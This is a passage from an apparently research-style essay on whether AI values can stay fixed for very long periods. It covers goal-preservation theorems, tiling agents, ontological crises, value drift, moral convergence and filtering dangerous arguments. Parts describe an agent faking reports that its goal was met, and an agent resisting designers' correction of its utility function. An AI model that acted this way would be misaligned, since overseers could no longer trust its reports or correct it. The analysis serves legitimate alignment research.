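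Bostrom mentions two exceptions that don't involve rivals. One is an agent that wants to become more compassionate, and the other is an agent that deletes part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. The second seems a minor danger if storage needs as few resources as the earlier calculations suggest, but a guardian trying to save resources might discard a rule about something expected only once in ten million years.

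An agent with several goals may also sacrifice one to the others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to arguments about self-preservation on the grounds that what serves one goal may not serve an agent's whole set of goals. The same objection applies to goal preservation. An AI that wanted both to make paperclips and to have good relations with its makers might give up its goal of making paperclips if its makers hated them.

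In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and works out which choices would tend to be rational. He finds a bias towards preserving desires. This supports Omohundro and Bostrom, but a bias is much weaker than the near-certainty needed for values to last a million years.

### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the informal argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action and its own utility function for the next step. The utility function, *u*, gives each possible history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores of future steps, multiplying each successive score by another factor of γ, a number just below 1, so that later steps count for less. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

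An agent that can change itself has to settle two things that an ordinary agent can ignore. One is whether to score the future by its present utility function or by whichever one it will have at the time. The other is whether to predict its future behaviour on the assumption that it stays as it is, or to allow for the effects of the change. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then.
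- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on behaving as it does now whatever changes it makes.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would alter its behaviour.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the highest possible total is 10. If the AI keeps its goal, it will play well and earn an average of 0.6 a step. If it uses the bug, it will play carelessly and earn only 0.05 a step by the old standard. From the next step on, the three agents calculate:

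| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of using the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because it will then give every future the highest possible score. The ignorant agent would never deliberately make itself worse at chess, but it may do so by accident because it sees no difference between actions that would have this effect and actions that wouldn't. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

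The proof for realistic agents works by induction. Suppose the original agent chooses perfectly, by its own utility function and beliefs. If a possible successor would act worse than the original after some observation that the agent thinks could occur, then switching to that successor has a lower expected score than making no change, so the agent won't do it. Its actual successor therefore also acts perfectly by the original standard, and will choose its own successor equally well. The agent does exactly as well by its original utility function as it would have done without any changes, however many it makes, so the hazard rate from deliberate changes of goal is zero.

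Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that it still makes only harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

This strong result depends on strong assumptions. Everitt and colleagues admit that part of it is nearly tautological, because they define a realistic agent as one that does whatever scores best on its original utility function. They also assume that the agent's observations never depend on how it has modified itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where someone inspects the agent's goal and responds to it, such as the bribes, threats and bargains described above.

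The agent may also keep its goal but fake the evidence that it has been met. The chess player would refuse to rewrite its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Likewise, a guardian whose goal depended on reports of free elections could keep that goal and falsify the reports.

Everitt and colleagues point out that goal preservation can also be unwelcome. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges later versions of the function by the first one. Founders who wanted their guardian to keep refining its values would have to write the method of refinement into its fixed goal.

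### Small mistakes that grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the theorem if the agent is slightly imperfect in one of four ways:

- It has a slightly wrong utility function.
- It has slightly wrong beliefs about the world.
- It gives too little weight to the future.
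- It sometimes chooses an action that is slightly worse than the best one.

The first three defects do limited harm. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal will protect that goal exactly, so the error never grows. If its utility function is off by at most 0.001 a step and γ is 0.99, it can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 100, however long it has been modifying itself. Wrong beliefs and impatience can also do harm, but the ability to self-modify does not make them worse.

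Imperfect choice is different. Suppose the agent's choices at the start may fall short of the best possible total by up to ε. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step *t* the expected loss from then on can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can therefore grow exponentially until it is total. With γ = 0.99 again and ε = 0.01, one ten-thousandth of the maximum, the possible loss reaches 1 per cent of the maximum after about 460 steps and 100 per cent after about 920.

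The cause is discounting. To the original agent, a disaster 917 steps away matters only one ten-thousandth as much as the same disaster now. If it chooses a successor that will ruin everything at that point, it therefore calculates a loss of 0.01, which is within its margin of error. The successor can be a much worse optimiser than the original. A perfect agent wouldn't make this mistake, because it accepts no avoidable loss, however heavily discounted.

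If each step is a year, this agent's guarantee runs out in less than a thousand years. To make it last a million years with the same relative error, the agent would have to discount the future by less than about 1 in 100,000 a year. An agent that gave every year equal weight would avoid the exponential growth. By the same argument, if its choices came within one ten-thousandth of the best possible total over a million years, it could lose at most a hundred years' worth of value, but choosing that well for that long would be extremely hard. Tětek and colleagues note that discounting conflicts with the long-termist outlook, but that designers might still use it because planning for the distant future takes too much computation.

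The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that real agents would deteriorate this quickly, or at all. The model assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and it leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. Tětek and his co-authors suspect that more realistic models would give similar results over long periods, but they have not proved this.

One part of their theorem supports the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*. If the original agent would still choose within ε of the best, putting it back in charge loses at most ε and may recover far more. In the model, the restored agent knows everything that has happened since, and this knowledge doesn't make its choices worse. The nearest real equivalent would be a fresh copy of a stored mind, given a full and honest briefing. But the institution would have to restore the original from outside, because a successor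 that has gone wrong has no reason to do so.

### Proving that a successor is safe

A realistic agent has to predict how its successor will behave. If the successor is cleverer, the agent can't work out everything it will do, so it needs some general reason to trust it. An agent that could work out everything would have little reason to build the successor. If an AI rewrote itself every day for a million years, it would have 365 million successors. For an even chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the risk at each rewrite could be no higher than about 2 in a billion.

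Mathematical proof might offer that much confidence. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that researchers use the term "tiling agents" for agents that create similar or better versions of themselves, which then do the same. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a basic difficulty for such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

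Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, but it knows that the successor will act only on proofs from *T*. It could therefore approve the successor if it could prove, for every action, that

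if *T* proves the action safe, then the action is safe.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that whatever it proves is true, even though anyone who trusts *T* will find this obvious. By his theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for some statement *P*, then *T* already proves *P*. An agent that could prove the principle above for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including plainly disastrous ones. And if *T* could prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for every *P*, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

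The successor may be perfectly safe. The obstacle is that the agent can't prove it by this route, even though the two reason identically.

An agent can, however, trust a successor with weaker axioms. We can start with a system *T*₀, define *T*₁ as *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. After a hundred rewrites the process must stop. This is unsatisfying for an agent that improves itself forever, since each generation accepts slightly fewer proofs than its parent. But a lock-in that needs 365 million rewrites could in principle start at level 365 million, and the systems would differ only in how far they trusted other systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method that lets parent and successor share the same axioms, but its guarantee weakens slightly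 with each generation.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements, and it sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm comes to trust its own future probabilities. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, then under that supposition it gives the statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more now. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the trust is only approximate.

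"Logical Induction" shows that a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in its later beliefs. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and they cover only beliefs. An agent could fully trust its successor's mathematics and still have no assurance about the goals the successor would use it to pursue.

The more recent *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* deals directly with choices. It extends a 2025 theorem about when an agent will see no advantage in modifying itself. The original theorem required exact knowledge of future choices, but the extension allows approximate knowledge, and any error adds to the final result without growing. This is more encouraging than the exponential losses that Tětek and colleagues found, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its design. That would require the errors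 to shrink to zero as the agent learned, in every situation its modifications might lead to.

An institution might be able to avoid the problem by keeping its top level fixed, so that it never has to approve its own replacement. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling agents, asked whether an AI's learning process could work this way, with everything below the top level becoming more powerful. A fixed top level would suit founders who cared more about stability than progress, but it might eventually fail to understand the system it oversees.

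Engineers who build self-improving AI today don't wait for proofs before letting it change itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions with higher scores on programming tests. It reports that a high score is an imperfect guide to how much a version's descendants will improve. The tests give no information about whether the descendants will keep the same values.

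### The timing problem

Everything so far assumes that a rational agent will judge a change of goal by the goal it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but claim that an agent makes no mistake by abandoning a goal.

They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on the first, because they want their argument to apply to agents with any goals. But before an agent drops a goal, it hasn't yet failed at anything, and afterward it no longer has that end, so it can't be failing to take the means to it.

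*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that if Ronya wants to minimise the number of times she turns down cake, she should see on Monday that keeping the goal leads to no failures and dropping it leads to one. Southan replied that dropping it also leads to no failures, because by Tuesday the goal is no longer hers.

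That reply depends on counting failures. If Ronya instead counts successes, keeping the goal leads to one cake that she wanted and ate, while dropping it leads to none. So she has a reason to keep the goal even if she ignores anything that happens after a goal has lapsed.

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall will stay unpainted. Another reader argued that not pressing it is irrational on the first day, whatever she wants the next day, because she still wants a blue wall and pressing the button is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that an agent normally has to secure the means it will need later, but not when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that loses a goal never fails to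 achieve it while still having it. The reader replied that Marian is still irrational, because irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means.

The reader's argument seems stronger. If Marian sold her only paintbrush on the first day, she would be irrational that day, even though the sale would not affect the wall until the second. Southan and colleagues' reason for treating the goal differently from the brush assumes that a goal matters only while someone has it. But most goals are about the world. A person who wants to prevent a war wants there to be no war, whether or not they still care next year.

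The mistake also might not occur at any single moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If that is right, Southan and colleagues could be correct about every moment and still wrong about the two days together.

Several readers thought the argument applied only to short-sighted agents, or to agents that score each moment by whatever goal they have at the time. The second kind is the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which has an incentive to switch to an easier goal. Southan rejected the comparison because he was arguing only that abandoning a goal is permissible, not that an AI would do so. He also allowed that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, for instance because its makers had built it to care about things as humans do.

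Given this concession, the timing problem weakens the feasibility premise less than it weakens the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI, including one that nobody designed with care, would make its goals permanent. The premise requires only that someone could build an agent that keeps its goals, and designers could deliberately make an agent score the future by its present goals.

### What the proofs leave out

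The theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to an agent that perfectly maximises an explicit utility function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, similarly argues that the informal case for a permanent goal depends on an agent that only maximises its utility function and is clever enough to see which actions would alter that function.

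Tětek and colleagues relax the requirement that the agent's beliefs be accurate, but their agent still knows in advance every kind of observation it could make, and its utility function scores every possible history. Real goals refer to things like people and elections. If an agent adopts a new picture of the world that no longer contains those things, it faces an ontological crisis, which can't arise in these models.

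The models also put the agent outside its environment, and it changes only when it chooses to, through a special kind of action. A real mind is part of the world, and a persuasive argument or a long run of unusual cases could change its values without its deciding to change them. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not even be possible to define self-modification once an agent is part of its environment.

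This matters most for the kind of AI that Finnveden had in mind, whose values are spread through its reasoning. None of the proofs covers it. In these models, a "policy" is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, so it already includes how the agent will respond to whatever it learns. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms therefore follow a single policy throughout, even as their behaviour changes. A guardian whose interpretation of "free elections" slowly shifted might never have modified itself as the theorem defines self-modification.

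Such an AI can have a utility function and still fail to protect the founders' values. Everitt and colleagues note that, without self-modification, any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility to exactly that behaviour. Even a guardian that slowly betrays its constitution maximises a utility function that rewards the betrayal. To protect the founders' values, designers would have to show that the AI's behaviour maximises a utility function that the founders would recognise as theirs.

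An AI with scattered values might still refuse an edit if it could see that the edit would turn it against something it cared about. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, Gandhi would presumably refuse to become someone willing to murder. Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument gives some support for expecting the same of an AI. But the argument applies only to changes that the AI can foresee and recognise as changes of value, and the AI may be unable to do either when its values drift gradually.

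## Philosophical arguments that fixed values would not stay fixed

Even without a storage error or a rival, a guardian that never edits its goals could end up serving different ones. It might come to understand the world in terms that leave its goal without a clear meaning. It might learn things that change its judgements, and nobody could distinguish that change from drift. Or it might reason its way to moral views that every careful thinker would reach.

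### Goals about things that turn out not to exist

People sometimes discover that a goal rested on a mistaken picture of the world. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a religious believer who loses faith in God and has to rethink what to want. In this literature, an ontology is a model of what the world contains, and an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology that leaves out the things its goals refer to.

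The same could happen to an AI, as de Blanc explained in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An AI taught classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by a certain kind of atomic movement. If it later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not mention atoms at all. The goal then gives it no way to rank the states in that model.

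Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the AI's sensors report, since the sensors stay the same when the theory changes. But people usually want an AI to change the world itself, and an AI whose goal depends only on a signal may tamper with whatever produces it.

De Blanc tries to translate the goal instead. Let *U* be the utility function that scores each state of the old model. The AI looks for a function φ that matches each state of the new model with its likeliest counterparts in the old one, giving a probability to each. It then scores a new state *s* by the average score of its old counterparts *o*, weighted by probability:

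*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*).

To find φ, the AI also needs a function that translates from old to new, and it searches for the pair of functions that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. If the AI translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back, the result should nearly match the new model's own prediction. The two models should also make similar predictions about what the AI will see.

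In de Blanc's test case, an AI believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the translation that a computer search found, rounded slightly. The last column shows the result of using the same translation for a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

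| New square | Old counterpart | Score if the goal is the right-hand end | Score if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because the right-hand end stands out in both models. The other goal becomes less precise, and the AI now gives half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor, which its designers may never have wanted.

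Blurring could build up over many scientific revolutions. In de Blanc's results, translating from four squares to five and back preserves the two ends perfectly but shrinks the difference between the two middle squares by about 30 per cent. Ten round trips would leave only about 3 per cent of that difference. An institution could prevent this by storing the original model and translating directly from it each time, but the gap between the original model and the current one would widen as physics advanced.

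De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. The search also produced different translations from different starting points, so an AI's new goal might depend on where the search started.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

Some concepts may be safe from this problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one reasoner, Alice, can be certain that her concepts are recoverable from the model of another, Bob. The two make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each reasoner's variables must account for everything the two sets have in common. Alice's concept is certain to translate if it meets two conditions:

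- *Mediation.* Once she knows its value, neither set of observations gives her any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy.* She could work out its value from either set alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is an example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, Alice could find the temperature from any one region, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about a distant region from the details of that one. Bob's variables must capture everything the two regions have in common, including the temperature, so they must determine it, whatever he calls them. De Blanc's AI could therefore probably recover its goal after learning quantum physics. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further assumptions, this guarantee holds only for natural latents, and that it holds approximately when the conditions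 are approximately met.

Natural latents do not always exist, and it is far from clear that moral and political concepts qualify. "Person" may come close today, because a face, a fingerprint and a set of memories usually all identify the same individual. If people could copy their minds, the same memories might belong to three billion individuals, and redundancy would fail. So a concept that is natural in the founders' world could stop being natural later. The theorem also covers only whether a mind could recover the old concept, not whether it would still care about it.

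### Rules for a world nobody foresaw

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that no goal is ever completely well defined. He uses an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which an AI that makes paperclips has used up all the paper in the world and everyone who might use a paperclip. The AI must then decide whether a piece of bent wire is still a paperclip if nobody can ever use it as one, and its answer will determine what it does with the rest of the universe.

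Specifying an exact alloy and shape would not permanently fix what a goal means, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can change. A future guardian might find our concepts as puzzling as we find phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. It would then have to choose between what the founders meant and what they would have meant if they had known more. Lawyers have long disagreed about the same choice in interpreting constitutions.

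A powerful AI might also create situations that its rules do not fit. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of designers who train an AI to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The AI later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its conclusions. "Transparency" could now mean either explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the designers did not choose between these meanings because the difference did not yet matter when they wrote the rule. "Consent" might become ambiguous in the same way if people approved an AI's plans only because it had cultivated their trust.

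Spizzirri combines this difficulty with two older ones. David Hume observed that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale for ranking them. Remedies for one difficulty tend to run into another. For example, collecting more data on people's choices does not help much if those choices reflect conflicting values. Spizzirri thinks these problems start when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs.

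Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that anyone could write a complete specification of values in the first place. An AI writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers, far too many to score one by one, and real life offers even more possibilities. Living things cope by using many partial and often conflicting values, which direct their attention to what is relevant. Language models absorb similar values from human writing. Heylighen concludes that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function, and that an AI forced to serve only one would be less intelligent.

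These arguments count heavily against trying to lock in values by writing a formula and building a machine to maximise it exactly. But lock-in doesn't require exact maximisation. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing whole minds, which would include the unstated values that Heylighen thinks nobody could list. His view that knowledge and values are inseparable is a stronger objection to lock-in, since it suggests that a stored mind could not learn much without changing what it cares about.

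Berlin's point barely weakens the feasibility premise. If there is no correct way to weigh liberty against equality, founders can still choose one arbitrarily, and it may be just as stable. Spizzirri wants AI that stays aligned with human values under new conditions, but lock-in requires only that some set of values lasts. He also says his arguments do not prove that every closed specification must fail.

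The argument that concepts split is harder to dismiss. Each time a concept splits, the guardian has to choose a meaning, and ten independent two-way splits would produce 1,024 possible versions of the founders' values. If a well-informed observer could predict the guardian's choices, its values would still be locked in, though perhaps in a form the founders would hate. If the choices depended on accidents of history, the range of outcomes would widen with every split. Crude goals, such as a ban on nuclear explosions, are safer because they would produce few borderline cases, whereas a duty to protect human dignity would produce them constantly.

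Spizzirri instead proposes an AI whose values keep developing through its dealings with others. Founders could try to lock in the rule for how values develop, but that rule would also contain concepts that might split.

### When a change of mind is drift

A guardian that keeps learning will sometimes disagree with its earlier judgments, and often it should. Suppose it has always allowed postal voting, then discovers that employers are filling in their workers' ballots. If it bans postal votes, it has changed its policy to serve the same value. But suppose it learns that advertisers can steer almost everyone's vote, decides that elections no longer express what anybody wants, and abolishes them. It may have understood the founders' values better than they did, or it may have abandoned those values.

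A change in values counts as drift if the original mind would not have endorsed it. To judge the change, the original mind must know enough of what the later mind has learned to understand it. But if it learns everything the later mind knows, it may become the later mind and share any mistakes that mind has made.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that an AI may have drifted after learning something new:

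1. Its wishes contradict a clear statement of the original values, in a way any sensible listener would recognise.
2. An accurate summary of its wishes or reasoning would convince a less-informed version that it had broken a rule that version never wanted broken.
3. Its judgement depends on something that should be irrelevant by its own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

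If the founders had written that nobody may ever suspend elections, abolishing elections would show the first sign. To look for the second, the institution could use limited AIs to search for the accurate summary most likely to draw an objection from a less-informed version.

These tests can give false alarms, because a good decision can sound terrible in summary. They can also miss gradual change, when each version approves a small departure by its successor but the original would have rejected the combined result. The institution can always compare the latest version with the original, but the original will need a longer briefing as the centuries pass.

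Wei Dai's hedonium example would pass all three tests. A civilisation devoted to pleasure accepts a flawed argument for switching to a supposedly better design for hedonium, the matter it arranges to feel pleasure. The switch does not contradict the goal of maximising pleasure. A less-informed version of the civilisation would be delighted to hear of a design twice as efficient. Because the whole civilisation shares the flaw in reasoning, every copy reaches the same conclusion, whatever order it hears the evidence in.

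This civilisation's values may not have drifted. It may still want pleasure but be wrong about what produces it, just as a doctor who prescribes a useless drug still wants her patients to recover. In that case its values remain locked in, though acting on them no longer achieves anything. But the argument might instead have changed what the civilisation means by "pleasure". If it now defines pleasure as a certain pattern of computation, and would accept no evidence against that definition, its goal has changed even though it still uses the same word.

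Dai considers locking in one particular design of hedonium instead of pleasure in general. The civilisation would then not need to interpret "pleasure", but the chosen design might be flawed. The civilisation could also accept a bad argument about how to produce as much hedonium as possible, for example an argument for making a worthless bargain with distant civilisations that it could never contact.

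A civilisation that maximised expected pleasure might even accept the danger knowingly. Suppose each new design doubles the output of pleasure but has a 1 per cent chance of feeling nothing, and nobody could ever discover or reverse the mistake. Switching everything to the new design multiplies expected pleasure by 1.98, so the civilisation switches every time. After ten switches, expected pleasure is about 900 times as high, but there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that no pleasure exists. Founders who wanted to guarantee that some pleasure survived would have to give their guardian an aversion to such gambles.

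### Would careful thinkers all agree?

Some philosophers expect moral inquiry to reach the same conclusions whatever values people start with. If they are right, founders cannot lock in values of their own choosing in beings that keep reflecting. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts this and mentions two possible causes of convergence. One is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The other is that distant civilisations might cooperate by reasoning about one another's choices. If either led all careful thinkers to behave in much the same way, the paper's claim that many different values could be made stable would apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions.

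Even a weak tendency for values to converge would be enough to undo a lock-in. If each century of free inquiry had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an argument that persuaded everyone, the founders' values would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

Convergence would still end in a kind of lock-in, because once all thinkers had reached the common answer, their values would be very unlikely to leave a narrow range. But early events would have had no influence on which values they reached. Convergence is therefore a bigger problem for long-termists who hope to affect the outcome than for the claim that values can become stable.

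Moral realism would not guarantee that people's values converge. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that someone who denies moral realism could still expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection. A realist could also think that one set of values is true but that people differ too much ever to agree on it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives several reasons why present agreement is weak evidence of future convergence. People with different values all want health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, they could pursue their final goals more directly, and they might stop agreeing. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become a state of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would seem poor to someone who thinks satisfying desires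 is what matters.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views might diverge as they do more. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles. AI advisers could correct factual errors and obvious mistakes in logic, but people who began with different values and trusted different methods of reflection might still reach very different conclusions.

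Such divergence would not help founders who wanted a guardian that kept reflecting. If reflection is partly a random walk, the guardian could drift from the founders' values even without converging on any moral truth.

### Can a mind reject its own final goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a brilliant planner might lack whatever ability that understanding requires. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wanted.

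*General purpose intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis against the common assumption that a sufficiently clever AI would discover the right morality. It aims to get people who hold this assumption to argue for it. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not how they develop. Paperclip makers might be possible at every level of intelligence even if none could move from one level to the next without losing interest in paperclips. A guardian that keeps learning has to keep its goal as it moves through those levels.

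Totschnig rejects the argument for goal preservation, which holds that an AI's final goal could stay fixed because abandoning a goal rarely serves that goal. He calls an agent fully autonomous if it can choose its own final goal (in Kant's phrase, "give oneself the law"). In his view, an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle justifies it, so it would not pursue whatever goal its makers happened to give it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from objective facts, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but Totschnig argues that on any of these views we should expect the AI to change its original goal.

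The weak step in the argument is the inference that an agent who recognises that a goal lacks a justification will lose the desire to pursue it. Parents can learn that evolution gave them their love for their children, find no deeper reason for it, and love them just as much. An AI could likewise know everything philosophers have written about justification and treat it as irrelevant. The Ethics Blog (2022), from Uppsala University, makes a similar complaint, suggesting that Totschnig projects human self-images onto AI.

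Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also connect general intelligence with the ability to question goals. A chess computer looks for the best move, but a person can ask whether winning the game is important. By the same reasoning, a guardian intelligent enough to run the world could also question its instructions. But it might question them and still keep them, like Häggström's paperclip maker, which considers whether ecosystems matter more than paperclips but uses the number of paperclips to decide.

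*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig by the computer scientist Louise Dennis, accepts part of his conclusion. Dennis doubts that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An AI with the fixed aim of serving humanity could adopt and drop many lesser goals, and would stop making paperclips once people had enough. If designers could impose values that never changed, the AI might be both autonomous and reliable. But no AI has a perfect model of the world, so it might unknowingly choose an action that changed its goal. It might also change its goal deliberately if it used reasoning methods designed to cope with an imperfect model.

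The feasibility premise requires only that one possible kind of mind can keep its goals and do the guardian's work. To refute it, Totschnig would have to show that no such mind is possible, but his argument is strongest for minds that already care about justification. Some AIs may well care about it. If Heylighen is right that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, a guardian built from one might inherit the human habit of questioning whether its goals are worth pursuing.

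### If inquiry were forbidden

Even if free inquiry always led to the same moral truth, a regime could keep its false values by preventing people and AIs from investigating moral questions. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers thought even a global dictator would probably discover what was good and try to achieve it, given the right conditions. That may be true of a dictator who wants whatever is best and would change course on learning that he was wrong, but one who simply wants to be worshipped would have no reason to ask whether worship is a worthy goal.

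A ban on moral inquiry would be difficult to enforce among AIs that must think to govern. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using weak AIs to recognise troublesome arguments and keep other systems from encountering them. But a filter trained on known arguments may miss a new one. The institution could look for new ones by exposing a few isolated copies of its AIs to an unfamiliar idea and then testing their loyalty. Monitors could also check an AI's internal computations for changes in its goals without reading the argument that caused them, so that the argument would not persuade the monitors too.

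These methods screen ideas by their effects, which is easier than judging whether the ideas are sound, so they would block good arguments along with bad ones. They would also probably miss the argument for the new hedonium, because AIs misled by that argument would still appear to want pleasure.

The filter would have to be extraordinarily reliable if a single failure could destroy the institution. If a billion AIs each met one dangerous argument a year, the filter could let through no more than about 7 in 10^16 and still give the institution an even chance of lasting a million years. In practice, other AIs would usually notice an AI that had been persuaded and reset it. But an argument that persuaded one AI might also persuade that AI's supervisors if they learned of it, especially if they were copies of the same mind.

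*AGI and Lock-in* says that purely technological progress is unlikely to cause drift, so an institution might ban philosophy and let engineering continue. De Blanc's temperature example gives reason to doubt this, because in it a new theory of physics causes the crisis without any moral argument. An institution that allowed physics but banned philosophy might face such a crisis without the kind of thinking that could resolve it.

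The institution could also halt science and technology, but it would give up every future invention and, eventually, any chance of escaping the Earth. Even then, the world would keep changing. At the pace of the recent geological past, there would be roughly ten ice ages in a million years, and people's languages and customs would change many times unless the institution controlled those as well.

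An institution that has stopped thinking can still pursue some values but not others. If the founders wanted priests to perform certain rites for ever, priests who never ask why are doing what the founders wanted. But if the founders wanted their guardian to do what is right and to keep finding out what that is, a ban on inquiry would violate their own rule for revising values. The institution would then have drifted from its values on the first day, even if it stayed stable afterwards. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that even an incoherent set of values could last in this way, because nobody would do the thinking needed to expose the incoherence.

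Most goals lie somewhere between these two. An institution founded to protect free elections might keep counting only the votes of biological humans, a shrinking minority, and refuse to consider whether digital people should vote. Even if the electoral law had not changed, the digital majority could reasonably say that free elections had ended long ago.

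## Experiments on how stable the values of AI models are

Philosophical arguments can show that a guardian's values might change as it learns, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Experiments on language models come closer to an estimate, because researchers can retrain, restart and copy the models. But most of these experiments take days or weeks, and nobody designed the models to keep their values for long.

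### Where a model's values are

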